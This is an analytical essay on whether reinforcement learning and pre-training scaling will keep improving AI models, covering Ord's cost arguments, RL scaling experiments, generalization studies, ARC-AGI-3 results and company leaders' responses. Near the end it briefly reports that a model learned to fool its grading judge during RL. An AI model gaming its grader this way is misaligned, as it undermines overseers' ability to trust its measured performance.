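This reader suspected that models had also been overfitting to a limited set of problems, because extra compute had been cheaper than extra data. The reader expected the ratio to settle between 1.5 and 2 as companies spent more on data. A GPT-sized step would then need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL, which is still expensive but far less than a million times as much.

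Others thought the comparison missed the purpose of RL, which can teach skills that pre-training on ordinary text does not, such as operating a particular kind of software. Companies might therefore sensibly spend most of their compute on RL even if it scales badly. Ord did not expect companies to stop using RL, but he doubted that it would add much to their models' scores unless answers also got longer. He expected a slowdown in AI, but his main claim was that additional compute would contribute less to progress than before unless someone found a new way to use it.

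### Experiments on the shape of the curve

Ord assumed that the straight lines on OpenAI's charts were the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study led from Meta and published the same month, measured such curves directly. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and described a model's pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ by

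$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between $R_0$ and $A$. $B$ measures efficiency, and a higher value makes the curve steeper.

For ScaleRL, their best recipe, $B$ was about 2, so the model reaches 10% of its total gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$, and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase would add almost nothing. This is a tighter limit than Ord's straight line, on which every tenfold increase adds the same amount, but it applies only to a fixed model trained on fixed data.

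The curves predicted later results well. In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. When they ran ScaleRL three times, the estimated ceilings varied by about two percentage points. These forecasts covered a two- or threefold increase in compute, on new problems from the same collection that the model practised on, whereas Ord extrapolated over a factor of a million.

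The largest experiment also used little compute compared with a leading company's compute budget. It took as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's RL training of R1-Zero, though on newer chips. Khatri and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's RL training used only 3.75% as much compute as R1-Zero's pre-training.

Their results also show how much depends on the method. Calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. A larger model passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute the small model used. Allowing attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling, which supports Ord's view that RL's gains come largely from longer reasoning.

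Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) used the same study to question Ord's figure of 10,000. ScaleRL's line is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI had doubled the slope on its own charts, $s$ would fall from 2 to 1, the 10,000 would become 100, and the million would become 1,000. Epoch AI cautioned that ScaleRL had used much less compute than o1 and o3, but thought companies had probably improved their methods since then. OpenAI had little reason to make RL more efficient when it was a tiny part of the budget.

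Results from 2026 differ on when the curve bends. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. A matching model trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were good for mathematics and less reliable for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's April 2026 announcement of its Muse Spark model, in which Meta reported that training scores still rose in a straight line as RL continued.

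Results from Craftax, a game that researchers use to test RL agents, give another reason for caution about long extrapolations. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that no single straight line on a logarithmic axis described the best use of compute throughout training in the game.

Ord treated pre-training and RL as separate uses of compute, but each affects how much the other improves a model. To study this with little compute, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles. The more games a model was trained on, the more it gained from each tenfold increase in RL. A language model with 1 billion weights followed the same pattern in mathematics.

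The slope Ord measured therefore depends partly on the base models OpenAI was using, and a better base model might have a steeper slope. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute to devote to RL also grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. The models were tiny and played a game with exact rules, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a company should spend, but they give no sign that RL becomes a worse use of money as budgets grow.

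### New abilities or more reliable ones

A ceiling on RL would be easy to explain if RL only taught models to do reliably what they could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate $p$,

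$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

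Lucky guesses could produce the same result, so the researchers read solutions to the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, these were the problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. The researchers excluded one ambiguous case and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the other six. They concluded that RL made models more efficient at finding solutions within their base model's range and often narrowed that range. Distillation from a stronger teacher could widen it.

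On this account, RL uses compute once, during training, to reduce the compute needed at inference. A model that needed a hundred attempts to solve a problem can then solve it in one. This is very useful, especially for tasks where nobody can check a hundred answers, but further training adds little once the model succeeds nearly every time.

ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion after longer training. Khatri and colleagues report that the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The team found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, and the small model rivalled larger ones on some tests.

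Cheng and colleagues obtained both results with the same model. After RL on mathematics, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights did better on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME but solved fewer of its problems with 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task at which the base model rarely succeeded, the score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contests.

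They also compared the methods the model used before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about 13% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 attempts at that question. Those methods were not necessarily new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts nearly half the time.

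A rise in pass@k does not prove it either. If RL raises the pass rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the model could already find the solution before RL. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their mathematical model, RL only changes how common existing strategies are, but it can still widen or narrow the range of problems solved.

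A solution that a model produces once in 10,000 attempts is effectively unavailable to someone using it. Shen and colleagues found that RL on hard chess puzzles brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. How far RL can go therefore depends partly on compute, because a company has to generate about 10,000 attempts to see one such success. Better pre-training reduces the compute needed by making the rare solutions more common before RL begins.

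### The price of longer answers

Epoch AI agreed with Ord that RL often enables models to do harder tasks by letting them use longer outputs, which someone has to pay for, but disagreed about how long that cost would last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but reaching that score still cost only about a third as much as it had eight months earlier.

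Epoch AI very roughly estimated that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. The savings come from better chips, shorter reasoning and smaller models that learn from larger ones. Epoch AI acknowledged that small models trained this way are more brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured savings may be larger than the real ones.

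Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, had found a similar trend in a large collection of current and past prices for running benchmarks. The price of a given score had fallen remarkably fast in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. So the best available performance can become more expensive even as the price of matching last year's best falls.

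Ord's essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* suggested that the cost of agents' work may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do, according to the introduction to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays in early 2026. Epoch AI replied that every model in his comparison had been among the best when it came out, so the comparison could not show how quickly the same work became cheaper.

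Inference costs may also rise only because models are doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, separates this from spending more on the same task, and argues that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable increases in inference. In another analysis, Redwood Research estimated that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time, and that this percentage had not risen as the models improved.

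If that is right, a task that costs $1,000 in human labour would cost about $30 with AI, or perhaps $60 after allowing for failed attempts. AI would still be cheaper than the person if it used ten times as much inference, but a hundred times as much would cost several times what the person does. Ord's worry about the cost of inference therefore becomes serious only if models need much more compute for the same task and the price of compute does not fall quickly enough.

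A chip shortage could delay the savings for customers who want the best models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes such a shortage as likely if current trends continue, particularly for agents that work with very long prompts. It predicts that prices for the most capable models will rise, while small models will soon match today's best.

### Ord's position in 2026

By early 2026 Ord thought there was somewhat more room to scale RL than he had thought in October. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he estimated that companies could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training, then tenfold again. He thought they could afford the second increase because GPT-4.5 had used ten times as much pre-training compute as its predecessor. The two increases together would make training ten times as expensive, by the arithmetic in the table above, and would help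 about as much as ten times more inference, by his rule for the slopes.

Ord expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He guessed that scaling might matter about half as much as before. But he said the effect was hard to describe precisely and acknowledged that a new method could change it.

He also warned that the slowdown might not show up in the best-known measurements. METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete take little account of cost, so they could keep rising as companies spent more on inference. He thought RL had made benchmarks less representative of what models can do elsewhere, so its problems were somewhat larger than the scores would show.

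## Sutskever: models generalize worse than people, and research must replace scaling

Sutskever began where Ord ended, with the worry that test scores overstate what models can do elsewhere. In November 2025 he told Patel he found it confusing that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact was "dramatically behind". His main concern was poor generalization, whereas Ord's was the cost of further RL.

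### High scores and a returning bug

His example came from vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in plain English and a model writes the code. The user finds a bug and asks the model to fix it. The model fixes the bug but introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model brings back the first bug, and the two can keep alternating. Sutskever wasn't sure how a model that passes hard programming tests could do this.

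He offered two explanations for the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness. The first, which he called more whimsical, was that RL makes models "a little too single-minded", so that they fail at basic things. He also suspected that companies choose RL tasks with the public tests in mind. This would do little harm if models generalized well, since practice for a programming test would then improve their programming in general. He thought this choice of tasks, combined with poor generalization, could explain much of the gap.

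Slow adoption could also explain a small economic effect, though Patel rejected this explanation in December 2025, calling it "cope" for missing capabilities. The returning bug is weak evidence of a fundamental problem, because Karpathy found coding agents far more coherent within weeks of the interview, and no publicly known change in how the models learn accounts for the improvement.

Sutskever illustrated the argument with two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, and memorizes every technique. The other finds the subject interesting, practises for perhaps 100 hours, and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every contest problem ever set and then generate variations.

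Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such students have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate. The comparison is therefore partly about talent, since anyone who competes at the top after 100 hours is unusually gifted, and that gift may be what predicts the better career. The same student might do even better after 10,000 hours. Sutskever's comparison describes what models lack, but it doesn't show that narrow practice is the cause.

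Patel saw two ways to respond. A company could keep adding RL tasks until they covered good judgement about a codebase as well as contest problems. Or it could look for a training method that makes practice on one task improve performance on others. Sutskever was interested in the second, and he did not think pre-training had already provided it. Patel suggested that pre-training might simply include the 10,000 hours of practice already, in every subject. Sutskever replied that he did not think pre-training had a human equivalent.

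### Skills too recent for evolution

A fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the amount of data used to train a model. Sutskever said that the teenager knows much less than a model but understands what they know more deeply, and would not make the mistakes models make.

People may generalize better than models because evolution gave them most of the ability. Sutskever accepted this explanation for sight, hearing and movement. A teenager learns to drive in ten hours, but could already see well enough years earlier. Sutskever remembered being excited about cars at five and was fairly sure that he could recognize them well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of his time at home and sees little variety.

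Mathematics and programming, by contrast, are too recent for our ancestors to have evolved for them. Sutskever argued that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, the reason is probably not complicated built-in knowledge, and that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a recent skill can draw on old ones. Programmers use language, planning and the ability to keep track of several things at once, all of which had a long time to evolve. Sutskever's conclusion holds only if what people inherited from evolution works as a general way of learning. He also assumed that people learn these subjects well, and that assumption fits the researchers he hires better than it fits most schoolchildren.

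Patel then distinguished two ways people learn better than models. People need fewer examples, and they are easier to teach. A mentor shows a young researcher code and talks through ideas with her, without devising a reward for each lesson. Sutskever thought people could learn this way because they have a very robust value function. For example, a learner driver immediately senses how badly she is driving and corrects herself without a teacher.

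He suspected that emotions play a part in this. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought that evolution had built in simple emotions that guide human judgement, and that their simplicity makes them useful in a world very different from the one they evolved in. He acknowledged exceptions, such as addiction, and hunger where food is plentiful. He presented the idea as a suggestion, and a single case he had read about is weak evidence for a theory of learning.

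Sutskever was confident that value functions could be made to work in AI. When Patel mentioned the DeepSeek team's doubts about whether a model can learn to judge half-finished work, Sutskever said those doubts showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He expected companies to use value functions if they did not already, but thought the functions would only make RL faster.

That is consistent with Sutskever's use of a value function to explain human learning if what matters is how broadly the value function itself generalizes. A model that learns to judge half-finished proofs from the grades on finished ones may judge badly when the subject changes, whereas a driver can sense that she is losing control even on a road she has never seen. Adding a value function to present methods would therefore speed up training without supplying the generalization that makes the human version so useful.

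Sutskever said he had opinions about what would let models generalize as well as people, but he would not discuss them because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He argued that people show such generalization is possible. He added that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make it harder for models to match people.

### The age of research

Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into periods. From 2012 to 2020 the field was in an age of research, in which people tried things to see what would happen. From 2020 to 2025 it was in an age of scaling, and now it was back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He described these dates as approximate, and he had earlier told Reuters, in November 2024, that the 2010s were the age of scaling.

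Sutskever partly blamed the word "scaling" for every company doing the same thing, because people took it as an instruction. The result, he said, was more companies than ideas. He hesitated to call the growth of RL "scaling" at all, and thought companies should ask whether they could use the computing power more productively.

Sutskever claimed that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. Ord estimated that each generation of GPT models used a hundred times as much pre-training as the one before. Sutskever was saying that another such step would matter less than the earlier ones had. He did not say how to measure whether a change was transformative, so it is hard to say what result would prove him wrong.

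He also argued that new ideas need less computing power than people assume. AlexNet ran on two GPUs. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 GPUs for any experiment, which he guessed would be about two of today's. Patel objected that people adopted the transformer only because it kept working as others tried it with more computing power. He asked how a small company with 50 ideas would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but replied that rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and developing products, so the difference in research budgets is smaller than it looks. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI alone spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than Sutskever's company had raised in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI divides this among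 many projects.

### What he forecast

Sutskever's most quoted forecast was that what people were doing "will go some distance and then peter out". In the next sentence he said the approach would continue to improve but would not be "it", meaning a system that learns as well as a person. He said nobody knows how to build such a system.

Patel asked whether stalling meant that the companies would earn no more than the low hundreds of billions of dollars. Sutskever thought they could have "stupendous" revenue even if they stalled, though perhaps not profits, because he expected them to look very similar and have to work hard to differentiate themselves. High revenue for OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore consistent with his prediction of a stall.

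Sutskever gave 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045, for a system that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. Most AGI forecasts have a different target. He compared the system to a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who knows little, is eager to learn, and becomes a programmer or a doctor after release by doing the work. A model that already did most office jobs because a company had trained it on each one would not fit his description. His range includes Karpathy's ten years, but Karpathy was forecasting an agent that could do an employee's work.

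Press accounts made the interview sound more final than it was. In *Ilya Sutskever*, the Israeli technology news site CTech reported that he believed scaling "has hit a wall". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, summarized his view as scaling "flattening out" in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*. Marcus added that Sutskever was open to neurosymbolic techniques, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, but the transcript does not mention them.

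Within three days Sutskever posted a clarification on X. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder described this as walking back his comments about the end of scaling, but the transcript already contains nearly all of it, including the claims that improvements would continue and that something would still be missing.

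Only the point about stalling is new. Patel had introduced that word, and Sutskever had used it in his answer without objecting. "Peter out" also suggests that improvement stops, at least to someone who reads no further. The post rules out that reading and makes a narrower claim, that present methods will keep improving without producing a human-like learner. This claim is harder to refute because no benchmark score can do it, only evidence that models generalize, or learn, more like people do.

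### Does practice in one subject help in another?

Researchers have tested part of this by training a model with RL on one kind of task and evaluating it on another. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. RL raised the model's score under the changed rule from 11.5% to 15%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, lowered it from 11.5% to 3.4%.

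The difference was larger in a navigation task. The model trained with compass directions and then had to use left and right. RL raised the share of correct steps from about 81% to 92%, but supervised fine-tuning reduced it to about 1%. The supervised model had evidently learned to produce compass directions regardless of the prompt.

These tests changed a rule but kept the task, whereas Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between subjects in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities*. Among more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning, they found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other fields. They then trained one Qwen model on mathematics alone, once with RL and once with supervised fine-tuning. RL also improved the model in other subjects, whereas supervised fine-tuning often made it forget general skills.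 One likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own writing and changes it less, as the experiments with tiny adapters also suggest.

Both studies undermine Sutskever's whimsical explanation that RL itself makes models narrow, because RL made them less narrow than imitation did. The studies do little to weaken his main claim, which is that models generalize worse than people. Someone who could play the card game with jacks worth 10 would hardly need retraining to play with jacks worth 11, but the model still failed 85% of the time. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics still failed about 90% of the time at BoxNet, a planning task.

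The models in these studies were also small. Larger models may transfer more of what they learn from one task to another, but the companies that could test this do not publish such experiments.

### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

A more direct test would give a leading model a task it had never seen and measure how much experience it needed to learn it. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs public tests of how well AI handles novelty, released it in March 2026. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does and how to win. People can solve all of the games. A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, and trying everything at random earns very little.

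The best leading model scored 0.5% at the release, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing what stays in the prompt. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

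This is the best evidence against the broad form of Sutskever's claim that models generalize dramatically worse than people. Ten months after he made it, a model could learn the rules of unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people take, at least with the right tools. Its weights did not change during play, so it learned in context. The 37-point difference between the two harnesses suggests that much of the remaining weakness was in keeping track of earlier events in the game.

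The result is much weaker evidence of how efficiently the model acquired this ability. OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of similar games, and a score on hidden games would not reveal it. Sutskever suspected this practice of training on RL tasks that resemble the tests. People don't need such training, although most who take the test have played video games before. The games are also short and have clear rules, while a new job may take months to learn and has no on-screen score. When a session ended, Astra also lost whatever it had worked out about the game, unless someone saved its notes.

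### How much data a person needs

In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI* (also published as *The sample efficiency black hole*), Patel doubted that training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thought companies had mostly added more and better data. He saw RL as a way of producing data, in which a company uses computing power to find good solutions, then trains the model on them.

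He estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is correct for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the difference is 50,000-fold for a model trained on 10 trillion.

Patel's stronger evidence is about skills that models learn after pre-training. Companies that supply training data advertise for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He says teaching a model each of these skills takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, grading rules and explanations of their reasoning. An educated person can learn another programming language with far less teaching.

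This also answers the objection that pre-training merely catches up with evolution. Even if it does, Patel argues, a model that had caught up should then learn new skills from as little data as people do. Others object that people see and feel as well as read, which would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel replies that blind and deaf people miss much of this sensory input and are just as intelligent.

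Another objection is that larger models need less data. Patel puts leading models at about 5 trillion weights and the brain at 100 trillion synapses, so a larger model might close the gap. He tested this with the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022. It gives a model's error in predicting text as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. $E$ is the error that no model can avoid. More weights shrink only the second term. In the limit of infinitely many weights that term vanishes, and a developer can cut the data until the third term has grown to fill its place.

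For a model that makes the best use of its computing power, the second term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the third. The amount of data can then fall by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx \left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5.$$

Patel rounds this to ten. Many models have fewer weights and more training data than this optimum because small models are cheaper to run. The factor is larger for them, about 55 by the same formula for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and its 15 trillion tokens, but still far short of 50,000. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula describes one kind of network learning to predict text, so it cannot rule out that a different method would do better, which is what Sutskever is betting on.

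Patel thinks the companies' business could still work despite this gap. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer would not be worth training, but a model can be, because the company trains it once and then runs it in billions of sessions. Common office tasks are repetitive enough to train for in advance. Patel doubts that such training will be enough for jobs that regularly involve new problems, such as software engineering, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He says the companies plan to handle these jobs by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers improve sample efficiency.

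Several readers disputed the comparison. One, in an online discussion of Patel's essay, argued that people start with a brain that already works, so the fair comparison is with in-context learning, where a few examples or even one can teach a model a new programming language. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's number but calls pre-training the wrong loop to measure.

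Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support these readers, since it learned each game from a small amount of experience. But if in-context learning were enough for ordinary work, companies would have little reason to pay hundreds of experts for examples of each skill. Either the examples make models more reliable at skills they could already learn from a prompt, or some skills do not fit into a prompt. Patel does not distinguish between these explanations in his essay, and only the second would be the kind of failure to generalize that Sutskever described.

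Another commenter on Patel's site thought the preoccupation with sample efficiency led the field in the wrong direction. The commenter wrote that the human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that it is the most interesting kind of AI to build, and that copying the brain might take $100 trillion of research. They compared this preoccupation to spending a career correcting one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths. This argument is about priorities and doesn't contradict Sutskever's claim that models generalize worse than people.

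### Safe Superintelligence since the interview

Sutskever has a commercial interest in research replacing scaling. By the time of the interview, his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $3 billion, was valued at $32 billion, and had no product. It had much less computing power than OpenAI or Google, so investors had to believe that ideas mattered more than scale. He described SSI as "squarely an age of research company" and said it had made quite good progress over the past year, without giving details. He also said it had enough computing power to prove its approach was correct.

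In July 2026, Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), gained access to Nvidia's newest chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Nvidia also invested $5 billion in SSI, according to *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a total of $8 billion raised.

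Xataka argued that Nvidia would not have invested so much unless it was reasonably certain the work would lead to results. But Nvidia also sells the chips and gains from having another large customer. The deal fits what Sutskever had told Patel, that research needs only moderate computing power but building the best system takes much more. It would also make sense if his company had found its moderate computing power insufficient.

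Rumours of SSI's first model followed in August. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reported that the investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that SSI planned to release it that month. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in SSI, then wrote that he had been given access to what would be the most important model release of the year, but he did not name the model. Andrew Curran, who follows AI news, passed on an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a release might be close.

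SSI appears not to have released a model by early October 2026. 机器之心 noted in August that the company had published no research in its two years, and that its website had long held little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Sutskever's forecast extends to 2045, and nobody outside the company can yet tell whether its ideas about generalization work.

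## How the AI companies responded

The leading AI companies denied that progress was ending, but they disagreed about how much was still missing for general intelligence. Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of Google DeepMind's Gemini project, wrote when Gemini 3 came out in November 2025 that he saw no wall in pre-training. He thought post-training, the stage that includes RL, still had a lot of room for improvement.

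Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in Kantrowitz's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), recorded at Davos in January, that the company had never doubted that progress would continue and that it could still get more out of existing methods and data. But he thought AGI would probably take "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates were continual learning, better memory, better long-term planning, and a way to keep only the important parts of a long prompt.

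Karpathy and Sutskever had complained of much the same gaps. Hassabis's dates were also similar, since he put AGI five to ten years away. In a session with Amodei that week, he stood by an earlier and slightly more optimistic estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He sets a very high standard for AGI, which would have to be able to come up with a theory like Einstein's or a new kind of art like Picasso's, and control a body as well as an athlete does. Hassabis was therefore much more optimistic than Karpathy, whose decade was for an agent that someone would hire as an intern.

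He told Kantrowitz that nobody had solved continual learning. Google had just released Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's own data, and he called it "the first baby steps". He wanted a method that changes the model itself over time, as AlphaGo Zero's did in the much easier domain of board games.

### The same curve as pre-training

Amodei thought existing methods might be enough. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he explained this with an idea he had held since 2017, which he calls the Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis. It holds that clever new techniques matter little compared with computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that a model can keep getting better at. Predicting the next token and earning rewards in RL are both such objectives.

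Amodei said Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". He said scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of training, as on OpenAI's charts, across a wide variety of tasks, which would mean RL is useful for more than maths contests. But he did not say how steep the lines were, so Ord's objection to the cost of raising scores this way still stands.

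Two months earlier, Patel had accused people optimistic about RL of "laundering the prestige of pretraining scaling". The trend for pre-training had held over many orders of magnitude, and he knew of no well-fitted public trend for RL. His criticism was slightly unfair, because Khatri and colleagues had published one in October, though their experiments were small by company standards and their curves levelled off. Amodei's claim rests on measurements that only Anthropic has seen.

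OpenAI had meanwhile gone back to pre-training. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), published on 1 December, that the company had spent half a year strengthening its pre-training and could now compete with Gemini 3. He was still defending scaling laws the following June, in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). Chen's and Vinyals's statements count against Ord's reading of GPT-4.5 as a sign that pre-training had stalled, although neither company said how much computing power the new gains had taken.

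### From many tasks to general skill

The companies' replies make a stronger argument together than any one does alone. Between them, the companies argued that practice on enough kinds of RL task will produce general skill, just as training on enough kinds of text did. They expected long prompts to replace much of what people learn on the job, and AI that speeds up research to help find anything still missing.

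Amodei compared RL with earlier training on text. As he remembers it, OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about a billion words of fiction, and getting better at fiction did not help the model much with other writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and began to generalize. He once gave a model a list of houses with their sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. He said RL was now broadening in the same way, from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks, and he expected generalization to follow.

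Pre-training drew on a web that already covered thousands of subjects, whereas companies have to build each RL task and a way to grade it. If Millidge is right that neither pre-training nor RL generalizes very far, adding tasks will improve a model only at work similar to those tasks, but Amodei's argument depends on the model also doing well at work for which nobody built a task.

He said Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't, but he gave no examples. The public evidence is mixed. Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics alone improved a small Qwen model in other subjects. But Ashvin Nair, who worked on reasoning at OpenAI before he moved to Cursor, argued that RL doesn't generalize beyond what a model trains on, according to the description of Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*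 (2025). Nair now leads model development at Cursor, which trains models for one kind of work, so this view also suits his employer.

Amodei said there was a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel objected that if models really generalized, it would hardly matter whether work was easy to check, since people get good at both kinds. Amodei replied that models do generalize from work that is easy to check to work that is hard to check, but might not do so fully.

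Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was also optimistic about RL in fields where answers are harder to check. In April 2026, in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he compared working in these fields to very long tasks, because both require the model to judge unfinished work. A maths problem that takes a year has a clear right answer, but what to do on the first day is an open question. Pachocki thought that better pre-training already gives models some idea of what good unfinished work looks like. He reported encouraging signs from RL in these fields but gave no results. DeepSeek had tried to grade unfinished solutions and failed, and Karpathy had seen a model learn to fool the judge, so encouraging signs reported by one company are limited evidence that the approach works.

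### Patel's objection to hand-built tasks

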